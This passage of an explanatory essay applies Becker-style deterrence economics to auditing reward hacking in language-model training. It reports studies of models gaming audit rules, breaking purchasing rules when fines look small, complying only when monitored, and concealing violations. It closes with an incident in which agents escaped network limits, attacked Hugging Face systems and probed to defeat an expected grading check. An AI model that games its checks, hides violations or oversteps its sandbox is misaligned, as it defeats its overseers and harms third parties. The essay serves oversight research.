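pᵢ is proportional to dᵢ,

as long as no probability exceeds one. Survey statisticians call this Neyman allocation.

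For example, a batch might contain 1,000 passing programs, 900 short and 100 long, where 1% of the short programs and 25% of the long ones are hacks. The squared disagreement is 1 for a hack and 0 for a correct program, so d is 0.1 for short programs and 0.5 for long ones. The trainer can run 50 audits.

| Audit rule | Short programs audited | Long programs audited | Largest weight | Added variance per program |
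|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same probability for all | 5% | 5% | 20 | 0.65 |
| In proportion to the hack rate | 1.5% | 37% | 68 | 0.65 |
| In proportion to d | 3.6% | 18% | 28 | 0.36 |
| Almost only long programs | 0.1% | 49% | 1,000 | 9.0 |

With the best rule, 50 audits are as good as 87 with equal probabilities. Auditing in proportion to the hack rate is no better than auditing everything equally. It catches more hacks, but the few it catches in short programs have such large weights that they cancel the benefit.

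The last row shows the danger of very small probabilities. The trainer audits about one short program per batch and finds a hack in one about once every 110 batches. That hack has a weight of 1,000. If the trainer stopped auditing short programs, the variance would fall sharply, but hacks in them would go uncorrected. Tang and Wiens show in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* that the resulting bias equals the whole contribution of the cases that can never be observed.

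They also show why the trainer has to reweight. In their example, two equally common situations have rewards of 1 and 0, so the average is ½. If an expert judges one extra case in the first situation and the analyst adds it to the data without reweighting, the estimate becomes ⅔. Training on extra audits of suspicious programs without adjusting their weights would overrepresent those programs in the same way.

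A real trainer has to estimate d. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) estimate it from earlier audits. Their method estimates an average human label, such as how often people prefer one model's answers to another's, and uses AI judgements as control variates. It audits at a constant rate until it has at least 30 human labels, then makes the audit probability proportional to the predicted standard deviation of the human label, with a fixed minimum. It does not rely on disagreement between AI judges, because different models often make the same mistakes.

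On data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers, the method needed about 870 human labels to reach a given precision, while the best competing method needed about 1,100. The possible gain from uneven auditing depends on how much d varies, and is zero when all outputs are equally hard to judge.

Gao and colleagues estimated an average and did not train a model. Training is harder because the model changes while the trainer is learning where to look. If a new kind of hack appears in programs that earlier audits found safe, the trainer will give it a low audit probability, and a large weight when an audit finally catches it. Training can also amplify a disagreement, so d should include the size of the gradient. Li and colleagues use this fact in their rule of auditing the groups with the fewest passes. Their one run with unequal probabilities and matching weights lost little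 accuracy, but they first checked thousands of outputs to choose the probabilities.

### Accepting a smaller correction

A trainer can cap weights that are too large. If the trainer audits 0.1% of short programs and 49% of long ones, as in the last row of the table, capping every weight at 50 reduces the added variance from 9.0 to about 0.05, but it also makes the average correction about 25% too small.

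That 25% comes entirely from the short programs, whose hacks receive only a twentieth of the correction they should. The routine check still rewards these hacks in full, so the model can learn to hack in short programs instead. A minimum audit probability would be safer. If the trainer audits 2% of short programs and 32% of long ones, the largest weight is also 50, and the trainer still does 50 audits in total. The added variance is 0.49, less than with equal probabilities, and the average is right.

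Capping makes more sense when the trainer doesn't control the probabilities. Xia and colleagues use weights to correct for human-labelled answers that came from a different model. They cap these weights only to keep the calculation stable, and their proofs assume that the weights never reach the cap.

The trainer can also divide the weighted sum by the total weight of the audited outputs instead of by the number of outputs. This removes the noise from auditing more or fewer outputs than expected. If every gradient were 5 and the trainer audited 1% of 1,000 outputs, the usual estimate would vary by about 1.6 from batch to batch, while the normalised one would always be 5. The normalised estimate has a small bias, which shrinks as the number of audits grows. It helps little with rare hacks, because most audits contribute zero and the noise comes from how many hacks the audits happen to catch.

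Frankel and colleagues shrink the correction by an amount that they calculate during training. If B is the size of the cheap gradient's average error and cheap scores are plentiful, the share of the correction that minimises the expected squared error of one step is

B² / (B² + S/n).

With S = 1, ten audits per step and B = 0.1, the trainer should apply only 9% of the correction. This lowers the expected squared error of the step from 0.1 to 0.009.

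Over many steps, however, the noise partly cancels out while the bias accumulates. If the routine check always errs in the same direction, the shrunken correction has the larger total error after about 12 steps. After 40 steps, its typical total error is 3.6, against 2.0 for the noisy but unbiased correction. Reward hacking is this kind of persistent error, so a rule that looks best for a single step may let it continue. Frankel and colleagues also describe a variant whose bias disappears as training continues.

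In their experiments, shrinking the correction worked better than keeping it unbiased. It raised accuracy from 69% to 72% in the DPO test with 5% human labels, and by 1.5 to 2 points on school mathematics problems with GRPO. But most of the AI labels in their tests had random errors, which a model cannot easily exploit. Part of the gain may also have come from the AI labels keeping the reward model from fitting its few human labels too closely. When they trained a reward model with labels from an untrained network, which agreed with people only half the time and so contained no information about people's preferences, their method still reached 71% accuracy, compared with 66% for human labels alone.

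### Many small steps instead of one large step

Karampatziakis and Langford leave the weight alone and change how it enters the update. As described earlier, their rule treats an example with a weight of 100 as 100 copies of itself. For a linear model with squared error, the copies have a simple combined effect. If e is the model's error on the example, w the weight, η the step size and h the curvature, the new error is

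e × exp(−wηh).

The exponential is always positive, so the update cannot overshoot. One update with weight 2w has exactly the same effect as two updates with weight w.

The rule also makes the step size easier to choose. With squared error and no unusual weights, 31% of the step-size schedules tested came close to the best result, compared with 3% for ordinary updates. According to *Implicit Interpretation of Importance Weight Aware Updates*, the rule is part of the default optimiser in Vowpal Wabbit, a program for training on very large datasets.

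The shortcut depends on the model being linear. In a linear model, all the copies push the parameters in the same direction, so the rule only has to set the distance. In a language model, each small step changes the direction of the next, so the trainer would have to compute all 100 steps. This takes computing time but no extra audits.

GRPO would stop this process early, though. It normally stops discouraging a word once repeated updates on the same batch have lowered its probability by a set fraction, often 20%. Further small steps on a caught hack would then have little effect, whatever the weight. A trainer would have to relax this limit, which is meant to keep training stable.

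### Learning a reward model from the audits

The methods above use each audit only in the step where it takes place, but a reward model can learn from all the audits so far. With ten audits per step, it has 1,000 examples after 100 steps, and it can score every output without large weights. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, simulated robots trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well on all eight tasks as those trained on the true score, although training tended to be less stable.

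The reward model replaces the random error of the audits with systematic error. Random error may favour a hack in one step and discourage it in the next, but a reward model that overrates a certain kind of answer does so every time, and training makes that kind of answer more common. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers falls. The problem is worse when the reward model was trained on few human judgements, and it grows as the language model's answers move away from the ones people judged.

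Fresh audits during training help because they give the reward model data on the language model's current behavior, but it is difficult to choose the most useful ones. In the 2017 robot and game experiments, researchers trained several reward models and asked people about the clips whose scores differed most between models. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing clips at random. If all the reward models give the same hack similarly inflated scores, this method doesn't select it for human review.

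A trainer can use a reward model and still keep the estimate unbiased by using the reward model's score as c and weighting only the difference between c and the score from a random audit. The audits then correct the reward model's mistakes on average, including mistakes nobody expected. When the language model begins to exploit one of these mistakes, the difference grows and the gradient becomes noisier, but the trainer can see this in the audits and retrain the reward model. The correction stays unbiased only if the reward model scores each batch before it learns from that batch's audits.

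## Does a threatened penalty work before any audit takes place?

The corrections described so far all come from audits that have taken place. In Becker's argument, the threat of a fine deters people, and that threat stays just as strong if everybody complies and nobody is ever fined.

The threat of a penalty does not affect a training update. A trainer can raise the penalty for a hack from 5 to 50 in the scoring program, but until an audit catches a hack, every update is the same as it would have been with no penalty. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) account for this in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*. They use economists' vocabulary, but define a model as having an incentive to do something only if the training signal makes that behaviour more probable, whether or not the model reasons about rewards.

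The difference matters most at the start of training. In the earlier example of rare failures, about nine in ten training steps corrected no failures, while the routine check kept rewarding them and making them more likely. A person who knew about the penalty would have taken it into account before the first violation.

A trained-in habit has an advantage over a threat, though, because it does not depend on believing that inspections will happen. People may stop complying as soon as they hear that inspections have ended. The models that Li and colleagues trained with well-targeted audits still avoided hacks on new problems, where hacking carried no penalty.

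A language model might respond to a penalty before an audit takes place if somebody tells it the audit rule, or if it has learned to expect audits in certain situations.

### Telling a model the audit rule

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. Each model answered a question and then rated, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the question had influenced its answer. To audit a rating, the researchers changed that part of the question three times and calculated the fraction of times the answer changed. The model's penalty was the squared difference between its rating and this fraction.

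The researchers lacked the resources to audit every rating, so they compared two rules for choosing which ones to audit. Under the first, every part had the same chance of an audit, whatever rating the model gave it. Under the second, the chance was proportional to the rating, so they never audited a part that the model rated zero.

The second rule rewards dishonesty, even though it seems sensible to concentrate audits on the parts rated as important. If a part changes the answer half the time, the honest rating is 0.5. The measured share is noisy with only three trials, so an honest rating still loses 0.083 per audit on average, while a rating of zero loses 0.333. Honesty is therefore clearly better under the first rule, but under the second the model can avoid audits, and lose nothing, by rating everything at zero.

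A simulated agent that always maximized its expected score rated every part honestly under the first rule. Under the second, it rated 37% of the parts at zero. When a tenth of the audits were chosen at random and the rest in proportion to the ratings, about 98% of its ratings were honest again.

To see whether real models would do the same, Zhang and colleagues described one of the rules to each model, told it to maximize its expected reward, and offered it a menu of possible ratings, including the honest ones and all zeros. When the menu showed the expected reward of each option, the models almost always chose zeros under the second rule and honest ratings under the first. When the menu omitted the expected rewards, the models chose the honest ratings much less often. The researchers conclude that current models respond strongly to a stated incentive but are much worse at working one out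 themselves.

The near-perfect result came from a prompt that told the models to pick the option with the highest reward shown, so they only had to find the largest number in a list. The effect was much weaker in the version without numbers, which is closer to the position of a taxpayer who knows the audit rate and the fine.

In a third test, the models played several rounds and saw their running total. Proportional audits led to more zeros, most clearly in the two strongest models. These models were learning from penalties that had already reduced their score, although they learned from the text of the conversation, without any change to their parameters.

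### A purchasing agent and its fines

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) compares three explanations for why a model follows a rule. Deterrence theory predicts that compliance depends on the expected penalty and not on how the rule is worded. According to legitimacy theory, people obey rules they regard as binding, whatever the penalty. The third explanation is that rules work by signalling what is normal or acceptable.

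Twelve models each played a company's purchasing assistant and were told to save money. A regulation covered purchases above $1,000 and favoured suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400. The researchers varied the wording of the rule and what the prompt said about enforcement, and ran each combination 25 times.

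| Enforcement described in the prompt | Fine | Audit probability that would remove the saving |
|---|---|---|
| Audit "unlikely" | $2,400 | 100% |
| Audit "possible" | $4,800 | 50% |
| Audit "likely" | $7,200 | 33% |

When the prompt said that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. Adding the small fine and the unlikely audit reduced compliance in seven models and left the other five at 100%. The next table gives compliance rates for the five models with the largest reported declines under a neutral wording, which said only that a regulation existed.

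| Model | "Requires", no fine | "Requires", small fine | Neutral, no fine | Neutral, small fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 40% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% | 20% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 100% | 81% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 10% |

Each figure comes from at most 25 answers and could easily be off by ten points, but most of the declines are much larger than that.

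Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a well-known study of daycare centres, in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. The parents seemed to treat the fine as a price. On this view, people who are told about a fine weigh it against the benefit of breaking the rule instead of feeling obliged to comply, and here the comparison favoured breaking the rule.

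A simpler explanation is that when a prompt mentions no fine, a model may assume that breaking the law has serious consequences. Learning that the fine is small and an audit unlikely would then lower the expected penalty, and deterrence theory predicts less compliance. Gemini's results are consistent with this, since its compliance under the "requires" wording returned to 100% with the large fine. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations. It also does not test Becker's trade-off, because the fine and the chance of an audit always rose together.

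No single theory fitted all the models. GPT-OSS, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 complied at least 90% of the time under the "requires" wording whatever the fine, as the legitimacy theory predicts. Compliance in three others fell by 40 to 68 percentage points when the wording changed from "requires" to neutral. Deterrence theory cannot explain that drop unless the wording also changed the penalty the models expected. Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%, and the developers' descriptions of how they had trained the models did not predict it.

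Some models complied far more often when the prompt mentioned that another company had paid a fine. With the neutral wording and the small fine, this raised Grok's compliance from 8% to 92% and Gemini's from 12% to 80%. Other pressures could outweigh the threat. Under the same weak enforcement, every model's compliance fell to 9% or less when an employee mentioned an urgent deadline.

In all of these tests, the company would have paid the fine and the model would have lost nothing. The results therefore show how a company's costs affect a model's choices when it acts for the company, which matters in practice but differs from a model avoiding its own penalty.

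Researchers can also ask a language model to play a taxpayer or another citizen and vary p and F. The results are weak evidence about what deters people or models. The simulated citizens have no money to lose, and the model's training data probably covers Becker's theory and the experiments that tested it, so the model may repeat the expected answer. The choice of model and a few words in the prompt can also change the result a great deal, as the purchasing experiment shows. Even if the model imitated a taxpayer accurately, this would only show that it can predict what people do, and it might behave quite differently in its own work.

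### Learning when to expect an audit

A model may form expectations about audits without being told the rule. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* analyses an AI that cannot tell whether a task is real or a test. This uncertainty can lead an AI with bad aims to misbehave in a test, which exposes it, or to behave well in real tasks because any of them might be a test.

The arithmetic is close to Becker's. If misconduct gains 1 point in a real task and loses 99 in a test, an AI that cares only about its average score has no reason to misbehave once it thinks that at least 1% of its tasks are tests. The argument fails if the AI can recognize the tests, because it then behaves well in them and as it likes elsewhere, however large the penalty is.

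*Training Natural Schemers* (2026) measures this kind of difference as a model's compliance rate when monitored minus its rate when unmonitored. A model that follows a policy 95% of the time when monitored and 60% of the time when unmonitored has a gap of 35 percentage points. The paper predicts that ordinary models will carry the policy over to unmonitored tasks. But a model whose existing goals conflict with the policy can earn the same reward by complying only when monitored, so training may widen the gap.

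### An auditor with rewards of its own

In the economic argument, the authority chooses an audit probability and keeps to it. Agarwal and colleagues study what happens when the auditor is also a model in training. One model, the solver, answers questions, and another decides whether to audit the answers. Training makes good answers more probable if

p × (reward for a good answer − score for a caught bad one) > t,

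where t is the extra reward that a bad answer brings, for example because it sounds persuasive. This is Becker's condition with training rewards in place of money.

The auditor has a condition too. Let it earn c for catching a bad answer, pay k for each audit, and lose f for auditing a good answer. If a share q of the answers are good, auditing is worthwhile only if

c − k − q(c + f) > 0.

With c = 1, k = 0.1 and f = 0.5, this holds as long as fewer than 60% of answers are good. Above 60%, there are too few bad answers to catch, so training discourages auditing, and bad answers start to benefit the solver again. The only point at which neither model gains by changing is where 60% of answers are good and the audit probability is t divided by the difference in the solver's scores.

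Suppose that t is 1. If the difference in scores is 5, the audit probability at this point is 20%. If the trainer raises the difference to 50, the probability falls to 2%, but the share of good answers stays at 60%. The heavier penalty reduces auditing, as in Becker's argument, without improving the answers. To improve them, the trainer has to change the auditor's rewards. For instance, lowering f to 0.1 raises the share of good answers to 82%.

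Training does not reliably settle at such a point, so Agarwal and colleagues adjust the rewards during training. They tested this with a 7-billion-parameter coding model as both solver and auditor. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer, and the auditor could write one test that it expected the program to fail. After each of 80 rounds, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had recently led to good outcomes.

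At the start, 61.9% of the solver's outputs were wrong programs. That share fell to 28.6% with the controller, but only to 60.8% and 59.8% with two fixed sets of rewards. A solver trained without an auditor ended at 62.2%. Each method had a single run, so chance may explain part of the difference. On 400 problems from another benchmark, the controller's solver submitted fewer wrong programs than one trained with fixed rewards for correctness (57% against 84%), but it declined to answer much more often and solved fewer problems.

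The experiment provides little evidence about threats or rare audits. The researchers assigned the rewards by running the benchmark's own tests on every program, so they also knew about the mistakes the auditor missed. The solver learned from rewards and penalties it had received, not from ones it expected.

### Paying to avoid detection

Someone who takes a threat seriously can comply or try to avoid detection. Criminologists call it restrictive deterrence when offenders change how they offend rather than whether they do, and *Deviant Machines* (2026) finds parallels in the behaviour of AI systems. The economist Arun Malik analysed in 1990 how such avoidance affects Becker's argument.

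Take a violator who gains €1,000 and faces a 10% chance of detection. A fine of €10,000 is just enough to deter a risk-neutral person. Now let the violator spend €200 on concealment, which reduces the chance of detection to 2%. The violation is then worth

1,000 − 200 − 0.02 × 10,000 = €600,

and the fine no longer deters.

| Fine | Value of violating openly | Value with concealment | Best choice | Chance of detection |
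|---|---|---|---|---|
| €2,000 | €800 | €760 | Violate openly | 10% |
| €5,000 | €500 | €700 | Violate and conceal | 2% |
| €10,000 | €0 | €600 | Violate and conceal | 2% |
| €20,000 | −€1,000 | €400 | Violate and conceal | 2% |
| €40,000 | −€3,000 | €0 | Comply | – |

Deterrence now requires a fine of €40,000, four times as much as before. Concealment becomes worthwhile once the fine exceeds €2,500. When the fine rises from €2,000 to €5,000, the authority catches only a fifth as many violators, although nobody has stopped breaking the rules. An official who counted only the people caught might conclude that the higher fine had worked.

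The €200 is also wasted, since nobody else receives it. If many people would still violate under the largest possible fine, a smaller one may be better because fewer of them would pay to hide. This reason for moderate fines applies even if people are risk-neutral.

*Norms at a Price* (2026) argues that training against a detector selects for passing detection rather than for compliance itself. Such training can therefore also reward concealment.

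### Rare audits of agents that can conceal

Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, extend Malik's model to AI agents that understand the audit rule. A company that trains an agent writes the agent's objective, so the company can set penalties without regard to the agent's wealth and doesn't have to compensate it for bearing risk. Gans and Holden prove that rare random audits can then deter every type of agent if three conditions hold.

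1. Evidence of the violation survives attempts to conceal it.
2. The agent cannot find out before it acts whether an audit will follow.
3. The penalty can be larger than the loss of the task's reward.

For the first condition, let g be the gain from the violation, c the cost of concealing it, and s the chance that an audit still detects it. The company then needs an audit probability of at least

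p = (g − c) / (sF).

In Malik's example, concealment lowers s from 1 to 0.2, so p must be at least 800/(0.2F), or 4,000/F. With a penalty of 10,000, p must be at least 40%, and with a penalty of 400,000, at least 1%. Concealment means that deterrence requires more frequent audits or a larger penalty, but audits can still be rare if the penalty is large enough. If the agent can erase the evidence completely for less than it gains, s is zero and no penalty works at any audit probability.

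An AI agent may also be able to hide a violation at a lower cost than a person could. Gans and Holden point out that concealment need not cost the agent anything if it uses the company's resources. If c is zero, the audit probability in the example must rise from 4,000/F to 5,000/F.

The second condition matters because an agent that knows when an audit is coming can comply on that occasion and violate on all others. If finding out costs k, this plan is worth (1 − p)g − k, so the company can deter it only if

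p ≥ 1 − k/g.

Suppose an agent gains 1,000 by cheating undetected, and finding out beforehand whether a task will be audited costs it 200. The company must then audit at least 80% of tasks to make this reconnaissance unprofitable. The size of the penalty doesn't change that threshold, because the agent cheats only when it knows there will be no audit, so it never incurs the penalty. Rare audits with heavy penalties are therefore the most exposed to reconnaissance. At an audit probability of 1%, the agent gains 790 on average after paying for the information.

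If the third condition fails, the agent is protected from large penalties in the same way as a person without savings. When a task cannot be done honestly, stopping earns nothing, while cheating earns the task's reward unless an audit catches it, in which case the agent also gets nothing. Cheating is therefore better than stopping unless detection is certain, in which case the two are equal. With a reward of 1 and a 10% chance of detection, the company could remove the advantage of cheating by adding a penalty of at least 9 or by giving the agent a credit of at least 0.9 for stopping.

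Gans and Holden recommend such a credit as one way to reduce the gain from cheating, and it works even when the agent can erase the evidence. But it may encourage the agent to give up on tasks it could have done. In a test without an auditor, Agarwal and colleagues rewarded a solver for declining to answer, and it eventually declined almost everything.

Their model also predicts that more audits make the remaining violations harder to find. The share of violators the company catches can fall as audits increase, for the same reason it fell with higher fines in Malik's example. A trainer who catches fewer hacks should therefore check whether hacks have become rarer or just harder to find.

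All these results assume an agent that compares its options and chooses the best one. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a nominal penalty need not change how an agent ranks its actions. A large penalty in a scoring program changes the ranking only if training has made the agent act as though the penalty mattered, and that requires the trainer to have applied penalties.

### A check that did not exist

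An incident in July 2026 showed that AI agents can respond to an audit they only expect. OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks that required them to exploit particular weaknesses and submit a piece of text, called a flag, as proof. According to Gans and Holden, the agents escaped their network restrictions and compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many of them already had the flags but had obtained them in unauthorized ways. OpenAI's grading program did not check their methods, but the benchmark's published description led them to expect such a check, so they kept attacking other systems to look for ways to defeat it.

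The threat changed the agents' behaviour before anyone had applied a penalty, as it would with people, but much of the change was concealment. Gans and Holden find that the first of their three conditions held, because the evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter it, but the other two did not. The agents expected to lose at most the credit for the task through disqualification, and most of the tasks they discussed were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those that believed they were already disqualified had nothing more to lose, like Stigler's thief. And because OpenAI had fixed the grading method in advance, the agents could benefit from finding out what it was.

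*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), which models the same incident, attributes the danger to three conditions together: the agents believed in the audit, could access the records it would use, and doubted that anyone would detect them. In the model, changing any one of these would have removed the danger, but the test is useless if the agents don't believe in the audit. Blocking access to the records works whatever the agents believe.

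The model leaves out learning. The paper warns that agents that watched others attack for days without consequences would lower their estimate of the risk. The possibility of detection would then deter them less and less, unless they saw some attacks actually being detected.
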